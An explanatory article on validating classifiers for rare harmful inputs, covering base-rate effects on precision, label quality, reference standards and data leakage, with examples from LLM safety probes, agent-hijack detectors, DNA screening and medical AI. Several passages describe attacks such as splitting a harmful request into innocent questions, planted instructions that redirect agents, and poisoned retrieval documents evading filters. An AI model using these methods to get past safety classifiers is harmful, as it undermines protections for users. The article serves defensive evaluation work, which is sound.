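# How to validate a classifier for rare harmful inputs: held-out accuracy and prospective testing

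## Base rates, error rates and the two kinds of test

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Some classifiers look for inputs that are harmful and rare, such as a request for help with a weapon among millions of chats with a language model, a dangerous sequence among ordinary DNA orders, malware among everyday programs, or a cancer among screening scans. When such a classifier flags an input, the operator may block it, delay it or pass it to a person for review.

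Validating a classifier means finding out how often it will be right and wrong in its intended setting. Developers usually start by setting aside part of their data, training on the rest, and measuring performance on the part they set aside. The results are often close to perfect, but results elsewhere are often worse. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a detector of malicious prompts whose score fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test data came from datasets absent from training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

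Differences of this sort between the test data and later inputs cause some of the disappointment. But some would occur even if the classifier had the same error rates in use as in the test. When almost every input is benign, a small error rate on benign inputs can produce far more false flags than there are harmful inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each input, which should be higher for harmful inputs than for benign ones, and flag the input if its score reaches a chosen threshold (or operating point). In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and browsers. The detectors read the records of agents' sessions and look for sessions in which planted instructions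 have redirected the agent. They set their main threshold at the score that 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data reached.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more benign ones. A classifier that flags every input catches all the harmful ones, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish them from benign ones. The share of harmful inputs a classifier catches therefore means little without its error rate on benign inputs at the same threshold.

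Each input has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 95% of the harmful inputs and 1% of the benign ones.

| | Harmful (100) | Benign (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (10,094) | 95 true positives | 9,999 false positives |
| Not flagged (989,906) | 5 false negatives | 989,901 true negatives |

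The usual measures are all shares taken from this table, and they differ in what they are shares of.

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all inputs that are harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags: 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%.
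- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful: 95 of 10,094, or 0.94%.
- The flag rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier flags: 10,094 of 1,000,000, or 1.01%. It sits close to the false positive rate here only because nearly every flag is wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful one here. The classifier in the example is right 99.0% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, because it would err only on the 100 harmful inputs.

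### How the base rate sets precision

Precision follows from three quantities. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The term b × r is the share of all inputs that are harmful and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are benign and flagged. In the example these are 0.000095 and 0.009999, so false flags outnumber correct ones by about 105 to 1. The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that an input is harmful by r/f. Here r/f is 95, but harmful inputs are so rare that a flag raises the odds only from 1:9,999 to about 1:105.

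Better recall would barely improve precision. If the classifier caught all 100 harmful inputs at the same false positive rate, precision would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. At 0.05%, the classifier would raise about 500 false flags instead of 9,999, and precision would reach about 16%. For half of all flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly the base rate, about one in 10,000.

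*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic statement of this problem for security. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

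He then considered a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic recall of 70% and the same false positive rate, about 58% would be real. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the installation would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that such detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions, and that one should judge the number of false alarms against the expected number of intrusions. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had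 false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario, though a few came close to the rate it required.

Axelsson's frequencies were, as he said, assumptions. His argument does not depend on their exact values, but it does depend on how many false alarms an operator will tolerate, and people disagree about that. Drawing on research in plant control rooms, Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that a detector of malicious commands produced many more false positives than expected, and attributes them to the base rate. It still favours having analysts sift false alarms over risking a missed attack.

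Both positions are reasonable, because the consequences of a false flag depend on how the flags are used. In the running example, the classifier flags 10,094 of 1,000,000 inputs, and harmful inputs are 94 times as common among the flagged inputs as in the full set. That may be useful as a first filter before a more careful check. If a person has to spend a minute reading each flagged input, the review takes 168 hours. If each flag blocks a customer, the operator turns away 9,999 innocent people to stop 95 harmful requests.

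The results look much better for the unflagged inputs, 99.9995% of which are benign in the example. This figure makes the classifier look better than it is, because 99.99% of all inputs were already benign.

### Where test figures mislead about precision

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of harmful examples than real traffic does, because a test set with one harmful input in 10,000 would have to be enormous. These test sets are sensible for measuring recall and the false positive rate, but the precision measured on them is nearly meaningless for real traffic. The classifier in the running example would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful.

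Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors scored 0.879 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. By the formula above, the same detector would have a precision of about 80% on a test set where half the sessions were attacks.

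A commercial product shows the same effect. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. An outside company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned the study. On English test sets with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, precision ranged from 96% to 100% across six kinds of harm. For a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, Tuzhykov calculated a cautious lower bound on precision of 8% to 20%. The bound is low partly because the test was small. In three categories, the service flagged none of a little over a hundred harmless messages, which is still compatible with a false positive rate of around 3%.

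Researchers have known this for more than twenty years and still make the mistake. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security research. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds that researchers still have no clear idea of what a "low" false alarm rate is.

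Loose use of the term "false alarm rate" adds to the confusion. Axelsson defines it as the share of benign events that raise an alarm, but elsewhere in the same article he writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, which is the share of alarms that are false. In the running example, 1% of benign events raise an alarm and 99% of alarms are false. Readers of a claim about false alarms should therefore check whether the figure is a share of benign events or of alarms.

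The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate will be the same in use as in the test, but the false positive rate depends on which benign inputs arrive. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and changed only the proportion of hard negatives (benign sessions that resemble attacks), precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

The base rate is often uncertain too, and precision is nearly proportional to it when harm is very rare. If the example had 10 harmful inputs per million instead of 100, precision would be about 0.09%, and with 1,000 it would be almost 9%. Operators can estimate the base rate by sampling and labelling their traffic, but *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that daily estimates of very low rates have wide margins of error and suggests, among other remedies, pooling the data by week. It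 therefore seems better to state precision for a range of base rates than for one.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one input. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, Axelsson's installation would have one false alarm a day if the detector judged records in groups of ten, and ten a day if it judged each record separately. Someone must similarly choose whether a classifier judges messages, conversations or user accounts.

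### Held-out tests and prospective tests

These calculations take recall and the false positive rate as given, but testers have to measure them. There are two broad kinds of method. Testers can use data that already exist when testing begins, or they can commit themselves first and collect the data afterwards.

A held-out test uses collected data that the developers kept out of training. It checks only whether the classifier works on other inputs of the kind it was trained on, or has merely memorised its examples. When data is limited, developers can check the same thing with cross-validation. They divide one dataset into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. They then average the five results. This average describes five temporary classifiers trained in the same way, and developers use it as an estimate for the final classifier,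 which they train on the whole dataset.

Medical statisticians class both methods as internal validation, and some criticize the simple random split. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, point out that splitting a small dataset leaves too little data to build and test the model. With a very large dataset, there is little overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training data) to detect, so the split adds little information. They also object to calling the two parts independent, since both come from the same source.

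External validation tests the finished classifier on data from another source, place or period, to see whether its performance carries over to a setting the developers did not learn from. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) regard a single such study as a snapshot of one place, time and population, and advise never declaring a model "externally valid". Collins and colleagues see the same problem with the word "validated". People take it to mean that a model is approved for use, when it may mean only that someone tested the model, which may have done badly.

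New test data may also differ from the training data in only some respects. In a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, recall fell sharply on previously unknown attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the experimenters had changed the attacks between training and test but kept the ordinary background traffic the same, though he could not obtain the data to check. If he was right, the evaluation showed very little about how the detectors would handle unfamiliar benign behaviour, which causes most false alarms.

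In a prospective test, the testers fix the classifier, its threshold and the analysis plan before they collect the inputs or the outcomes. The test measures how the classifier performs on what comes next, when nobody can adjust it to fit known answers. A test on data from a later year is not prospective if the data were already on file when the testers made their choices.

Prospective testing includes silent running, laboratory tests and trials. In silent running, or shadow deployment, the classifier processes live inputs but its output does not affect any decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a hospital evaluation that initially worked this way. The software analysed real X-rays, radiologists could not see its results, and the evaluators reviewed those results later. Such a run can measure errors under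 real conditions, but it cannot show whether radiologists would act sensibly on the flags if they saw them. Laboratory tests suit predictions that an experiment can settle. For instance, researchers can record a prediction that a new compound is toxic, then make the compound and measure its effects. In a trial, people use the classifier and researchers compare the results with what happens without it, ideally after assigning cases to the two arms at random.

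*TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, mainly distinguishes silent tests from interventional ones, which measure changes in decisions and patient outcomes. An accurate classifier can still do harm if staff tire of its alerts or trust it too readily. Interventional trials cost much more than silent ones, so *AI as an intervention* recommends first learning as much as possible from existing data and silent trials. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* gives a full sequence of tests for its field: internal validation, external validation, a silent run, a small clinical study, a randomised trial, and monitoring after release.

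A prospective test can still be a poor one. According to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials in healthcare vary widely in their terms, methods and reporting, and no formal guidance exists. Testers can spoil a prospective test by changing the threshold halfway through, letting labelers see the classifier's output, or running the test for only a week at one convenient site.

Reviewers may also check only the flagged inputs, which is tempting when harm is rare. In the running example, reviewers who opened all 10,094 flagged inputs would find 95 harmful ones and could report precision correctly. The five misses would be among the 989,906 unflagged inputs, about one in every 198,000. Unless the reviewers also had a way to find misses among the unflagged inputs, they could not estimate recall, even if they had carefully fixed every detail of the test in advance.

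## Deciding what counts as harmful and who labels it

The running example assumes that someone knows which 100 of the 1,000,000 inputs are harmful. In practice, testers have to define harm, choose who or what will apply the definition, and accept that the labels will contain mistakes. Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on those labels.

### The unit and the target

Testers first decide what unit to label. A chat service could label messages, conversations or accounts. A DNA supplier could label each sequence or the whole order, and a hospital could label each patient once or every day. The choice of unit changes the error rates. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 2% of benign 20-message conversations.

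The unit being labeled has to be large enough to contain the evidence of harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to spot harmful replies from language models, but showed them only the last question and answer. One of the paper's attacks splits a harmful request into four innocent-looking questions and then asks the model to combine the answers. The smaller of the two main classifiers missed 50.6% of harmful replies under this attack, against 42.2% overall. The larger one missed only 11.6% under the same attack, so a classifier can sometimes compensate for the missing context. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels whole conversations because such attacks build up gradually. This gives reviewers more to read, and harm may come to light later.

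The next choice is whether to define a harmful input by breach of a written policy, membership of a list, or the harm that would actually follow. An input can meet one of these definitions but not another. In *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues (2024) compared four tools that screen DNA orders. The tools disagreed on 125 sequences from *Francisella tularensis*, a bacterium on official control lists. Many of the disputed sequences came from genes for routine cell functions, which the working group thought carried minimal risk but whose legal status was unclear. Flagging such a gene could be a false positive if the target is actual harm, even if the list covers the gene.

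A written policy is easier to apply than a prediction of harm, but it still has to specify whether it covers the user's intent or the content of the conversation. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, separate the two, a distinction that a single label can't record. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user innocently asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread, the conversation may have harmful content without harmful intent.

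The right label can also depend on who is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes 149 biology prompts that models should refuse for the general public but may answer for verified researchers. Policy can also change, as it did for the biology classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and old labels may no longer match the current rule.

### The reference standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical tests. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) treats a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present. The standard must not use the result of the test being evaluated. If the standard combines several methods, it includes the rule for combining them.

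Experts are the obvious choice for labelling specialist harms, but they are scarce and slow. Crowd workers cost less and suit harms that an ordinary reader can recognise. Language models can label far more inputs than either. A later outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis, can also serve as the label. It depends less on anyone's reading of the original input, but it takes time and may never be observed. If a service blocks a request for weapons help, nobody will learn what the user would have done with the answer. For some predictions, such as whether a compound is toxic, a laboratory experiment can provide the label.

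The FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity when no method is good enough to serve as a reference standard. The calculation is the same, but the name makes clear that the figure measures agreement with a comparison method that can itself be wrong. Under this recommendation, many recall figures for safety classifiers would have to be reported as positive percent agreement.

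### Why label errors matter more when harm is rare

Suppose a labeller reads all 1,000,000 inputs in the running example, finds all 100 harmful ones, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the benign ones as harmful. About 1,100 inputs are then labelled harmful, of which about 1,000 are benign. A perfect classifier, which flags only the 100 harmful inputs, would have a measured recall of 100 out of 1,100, or about 9%.

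The labeller is in effect another classifier, and the perfect classifier's measured recall is simply the labeller's precision. It therefore falls with the base rate in the same way:

| Share of inputs that are harmful | Measured recall of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9% |

If the labeller instead made no false marks but overlooked 20 of the 100 harmful inputs, the perfect classifier's measured recall would stay at 100%, but its measured precision would fall to 80%.

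Label errors can also make a classifier look better than it is. One that learned to reproduce all 1,100 of the first labeller's marks would score 100% on both recall and precision, although about 91% of its flags would be wrong. This is a risk when the same person labels both the training and test data.

Testers can avoid most labelling errors by measuring recall on a small, carefully checked set of harmful examples. The result then covers only the kinds of harm that people already knew how to find and recognise.

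### Training on the votes of seven judges

Jeon and colleagues used automated judges to label 563,216 pairs of prompt and reply. They collected the pairs by putting 9,968 prompts, often in the form of attacks, to 16 language models. Seven judges marked each pair harmful or safe, and the majority decided the training label. Two of the judges were specialised safety classifiers, and five were general language models with different scoring instructions.

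The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On the later test data, one judge marked 3.5% of replies as harmful and another 25.1%, so the choice of judge alone could change the apparent base rate about sevenfold.

For the test, the team took 1,400 items from two public benchmarks and collected 42,899 replies from four models. They reported F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1.

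| | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all test replies | 0.519 | 0.304 |
| Recall, all test replies | 0.578 | 0.854 |
| F1, all test replies | 0.547 | 0.449 |
| F1, only replies on which the judges largely agreed | 0.800 | 0.851 (0.894 in the article's main text) |

Jeon and colleagues take the rise in the last row as a sign that noisy labels limit performance more than the classifiers' design does. That may be true, but replies on which seven judges agree are also likely to be easier to classify. A better comparison keeps the test replies fixed and changes only the training labels. When the team trained on agreed labels alone, F1 on the agreed replies rose by about 0.05 for each classifier, to 0.853 and 0.900. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from dropping contested replies from the test set. Some of those were probably hard to classify and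 others wrongly labelled, and the study cannot separate the two.

It is also unclear what the test labels represent. The article calls them human-adjudicated, but it also says that they describe the benchmark prompts and that nobody labelled the replies. If so, a model's refusal of a harmful prompt would count as a harmful reply. The results do not fit this explanation well, because the two benchmarks consist mostly of hazardous prompts, yet only about 4.8% of all replies counted as harmful. That figure is implied by the larger classifier's precision and recall and the 13.4% of replies it flagged. The study is good evidence that measured performance depends heavily on the labels, but weak evidence about how well a vote of automated judges matches human judgement of the replies.

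### Language models as labellers

The best argument for using language models as labellers is that they can apply a long policy more consistently than people can. Berlin and Swanda wrote detailed policies for three categories of harm, including one for harassment that was over 300 lines long. Three people and three language models labelled 392 conversations under these policies. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 301 conversations per 1,000, and the models on 84. For harassment, the rates were much closer, at 43 for the people and 38 for the models. The people tended to put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or to react to alarming words without applying the policy's tests.

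Models can be consistent but inaccurate, because they can share a mistake. The method may also favour models, since Berlin and Swanda refined their policies by looking for where models disagreed, though on other data.

In their results on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, two leading models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed about harassing intent in about 24 conversations per 1,000, after weighting to match real traffic. The long policy reduced this to one per 1,000. In the running example, that rate would still mean 1,000 disputed inputs, ten times the number of harmful ones.

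On less extreme tasks, models can label about as well as a second person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its model judge and human labellers, compared with 0.76 between the humans. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found models better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

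Models can also be systematically too harsh or too lenient. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with three experts on chemical and biological risks. The judge ranked cases in broadly the same order as the experts but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. The paper therefore uses the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. A validator who needs a yes-or-no label has to check the judge's cutoff as well as its ranking.

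Technical failures can make a panel of judges look more divided than it is. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), five model judges agreed unanimously on 69.3% of 3,133 prompts. Among the 2,488 prompts for which all five returned a usable label, they were unanimous on 87%.

### How far experts agree on borderline requests

Evidence about how well experts agree on borderline dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) is mostly indirect. The three experts in the study by Jin and colleagues agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. But they were scoring how well models resisted attacks and how usable the harmful replies were, not whether a service should answer an ambiguous request.

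Marshall and colleagues had fifteen specialists with PhDs write 542 biology prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. This process should produce reliable labels, but it removes the cases experts could not agree on, so the benchmark is of little use for estimating how common those cases are.

Annotators seem to agree less as the question becomes more interpretive. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a model had explicitly refused, 0.49 to 0.61 on whether it had complied unsafely, and only 0.08 to 0.25 on the intent behind the request. However, *SciHazard* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.96 between a committee of models and experts, using explicit rubrics for regulation and intent. Clear rubrics probably help, but a weighted kappa penalises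 near misses only lightly, so it can be very high even if labellers often differ by one step at the threshold for blocking.

DNA screening offers the most direct evidence of specialist disagreement, though it compares the specialists' tools rather than their personal judgements. The four tools in the study by Wheeler and colleagues agreed on every sequence from one group of viruses, but conflicted on 11.1% of the *Francisella* sequences. Agreement can be high overall but much lower on the sequences that matter most. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* reports agreement on whether to flag for 80.5% of all test sequences, but for only 52.8% of those from threatening organisms. Most of the remainder fell into an "Optional Flag" class and were not outright disputes. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) found that every tool had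 a sensitivity above 95% on a baseline dataset from the US standards institute NIST. It attributed the remaining disagreements to different definitions of a dangerous sequence and different screening methods.

### Remedies and their costs

**Double labelling.** A second person labels the same inputs independently. This doubles the work, but when harm is rare, rechecking only the inputs that the first labeller marked harmful takes much less. In the running example, that means rechecking about 1,100 inputs, and a second labeller with the same 0.1% error rate would leave about one false mark if the two labellers' errors were independent. They often aren't, because the same alarming words can mislead both people. Rechecking also can't recover harmful inputs that the first labeller missed, and the second labeller will miss some that the first one caught. If each labeller independently finds 95%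 of harmful inputs, only about 90% will be marked harmful by both.

In adjudication, someone more senior settles the labellers' disagreements, as in *IndicSafe* (2026), or the labellers discuss them, as the working group did in the study by Wheeler and colleagues. This takes expert time and can mean that one person's or group's view is treated as the truth. Adjudicators should not see the classifier's output, since they may defer to it.

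Having experts re-label only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the original label biases the result in the classifier's favour. The classifier's score improves when the expert sides with it and stays the same when the expert keeps the original label. Nobody reviews the cases where the classifier and the labeller made the same mistake, so those still count as correct.

Suppose the classifier in the running example flags 500 of the 1,000 benign inputs that the labeller wrongly marked as harmful. Re-labelling every disagreement perfectly would correct the 500 that the classifier didn't flag, but the 500 it flagged would remain in the truth set as harmful inputs that it caught. Measured recall would be 595 out of 600, or 99.2%, when the true figure is 95%. Measured precision would be 5.9% instead of 0.94%.

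The same concern applies when researchers validate a model judge. *DailySafe* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual audit on 269 of 300 safety decisions (89.7%), after auditors inspected the disagreements case by case. If they examined the agreements less closely, that rate is probably somewhat too high.

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity by resolving only the disagreements, and it advises applying a real reference standard to at least some of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to calculate sensitivity, with approximate confidence intervals, when experts recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. In the example, experts could recheck all 595 inputs that both sides called harmful, but could only sample the roughly 989,000 that both called benign.

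Labellers can use an explicit "uncertain" class. Wheeler and colleagues kept an "Undetermined" category for sequences that remained unsettled after discussion. This avoids false precision, but testers may be tempted to drop the uncertain cases, which are often the hardest. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use. For unclear test results, it suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Testers can do the same with unclear labels. Suppose labellers could not settle 200 of the supposedly benign inputs in the running example, and the classifier had flagged 60 of them. Recall would be 95% with all 200 counted as benign and 52% with all 200 counted as harmful.

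## Splitting the data so that the test is not a repeat of the training

Even with perfect labels, a held-out score depends on which inputs the developers hold out. Most developers split at random, which works if the records are independent and resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Collections of harmful inputs often meet neither condition, because they contain many versions of the same few attacks and their harmful and benign examples come from different sources. Leakage is information in the training data or the features that makes the test easier than real use.

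### How a random split inflates a score

Near-duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose someone produced 1,000 harmful prompts by writing 100 templates and filling in each one ten ways. If a random split puts 20% of the prompts in the test set, almost every test prompt will share its template with a training prompt. The exceptions require all ten prompts from a template to be in the test set, and the chance of that for a given test prompt is about 0.2 to the ninth power, or one in two million. A classifier that has memorised the templates, but catches only 40% of prompts from new templates, would show a recall of about 100% on this test set. If the developer put all the prompts from each template on the same side of the split, recall would be about 40%. Deleting exact copies would not help, because prompts from the same template differ by a few words.

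Several records from one source cause the same problem as duplicates, even if none is a copy of another. Two scans of one patient show the same anatomy and often come from the same scanner, and one user's messages share that user's spelling and favourite phrases. If such records are in both the training and test sets, a classifier will score well just by recognising the patient or the user.

A random split also ignores dates. A malware detector may train on a 2018 variant of some program and then correctly flag the 2016 original, which it could not have done in 2016.

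Sometimes the way harmful examples were built gives away their label. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, studied systems that fetch documents and pass them to a language model. They tested filters meant to catch documents that an attacker has planted to lead the model to a false answer. The released code for one attack puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted document. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the system still fetched 93% of the planted documents, so the attack hardly needed the question. But the best published content filter in their test, which they had to rebuild themselves, missed 76.3% of planted documents, up from 19.1%. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used documents built this way. In another evaluation, the planted documents were 119–162 words long and the clean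 ones exactly 100, so counting words separated the two almost perfectly.

The same thing can happen by accident when harmful and benign examples come from different places, since any trace of the source then predicts the label. In their review of security research, Arp and colleagues call such patterns spurious correlations. They also list sampling bias and data snooping (letting information from the test into the training) as pitfalls.

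These faults have a long history outside security. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of published papers from many fields. Reviewers found faults in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry, 11 of 58 in software engineering and all 62 in radiology. The shares are not closely comparable, because the reviews looked for different faults and reviewers tend to look where they expect trouble. More recent work has found similar problems in classifiers that guard language models.

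### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's study of malicious-prompt classifiers used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety rules), instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The benign prompts are mostly ordinary questions, instructions and emails.

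The classifier was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every word or word fragment it processes. Developers train only the probe and leave the language model unchanged, so probes take little compute to train and run. Fomin's main probe used activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

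The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 mentioned earlier is in AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The 0.996 came from five-fold cross-validation. Six of the datasets had official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997. For the 0.912, Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format, trained 17 probes, each on all the datasets but one, and tested each probe on the dataset left out. The probe ranked about one malicious-benign pair in 250 wrongly under cross-validation and about one in 11 when the dataset was new. Across four language models, the difference between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

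The gaps in accuracy for the six datasets with official test sets varied much more:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy with whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
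| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's official test has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps deserve little weight.

The large gaps may have arisen from how the datasets were put together. Every mosscap prompt is an attack that begins with the same instructions about guarding a secret password, so a probe trained on some of them can recognise the rest by those instructions alone. The enron dataset consists of ordinary business emails. When Fomin held it out, the probe flagged about 17% of them, plausibly because the emails still in the training data came mostly from datasets of attacks.

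To check whether the activations reveal the source, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations the main probe used, and 96.6% on a version designed to be easier to interpret. Knowing the source helps predict the label, because six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. Based on the study's counts, always guessing the more common label for each source would be right about 90% of the time. The probes averaged 81.8% accuracy on unseen datasets.

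This shows that the probe could have used the source, but not how much it did. Fomin found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out. Deleting those features barely changed the AUC because others took their place, so Fomin does not claim that the 14 cause the gap. Single-label datasets don't explain all of the gap either, since it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels.

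Fomin tried seven standard remedies:

| Remedy | Change in leave-one-dataset-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the probe against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| A gentler version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
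| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Deleting 22 source-dependent features (on Google's Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset was the most informative failure. Performance rose by 21 points on one set of planted emails but fell by 34 points on a set of attacks through tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset seem to also carry some of the information about harm. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better version of one of them might work.

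One detail of the study may have lowered its main result, an AUC of 0.912, and another may have raised it. The AUC is calculated by ranking scores from 17 different probes together, so it falls if some probes generally score higher than others, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The study also found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them benign. Fomin writes that leaving out a dataset eliminates this leakage, but a held-out prompt's copy in another dataset stays in the training data, so the probes were probably trained on some of the benign prompts used to test them.

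### Probes that learned the form of a question

An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (2025), found far larger losses. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one benign dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The paper reports that it fell by 15 to 99 points on other datasets, but the detailed results show a drop of only 4 to 21 points on an unfamiliar benign dataset and 56 to 99 points on two unfamiliar harmful ones. The probes mostly failed by classifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign, and one flagged none of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

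Both studies tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench and AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, so their recall can be set side by side:

| Training data | Recall on AdvBench | Recall on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful dataset, ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| One harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval (Wang and colleagues) | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Every dataset except the one tested (Fomin) | 90.8% | 42.8% |

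Varied training data probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the probes also differ in other ways. Part of the improvement comes from the two test collections resembling each other. When Fomin left both out of training at once, recall on the pair fell from about 70% to 45%. Leaving out one dataset at a time was therefore still too easy a test of how well a probe detects new kinds of harmful requests.

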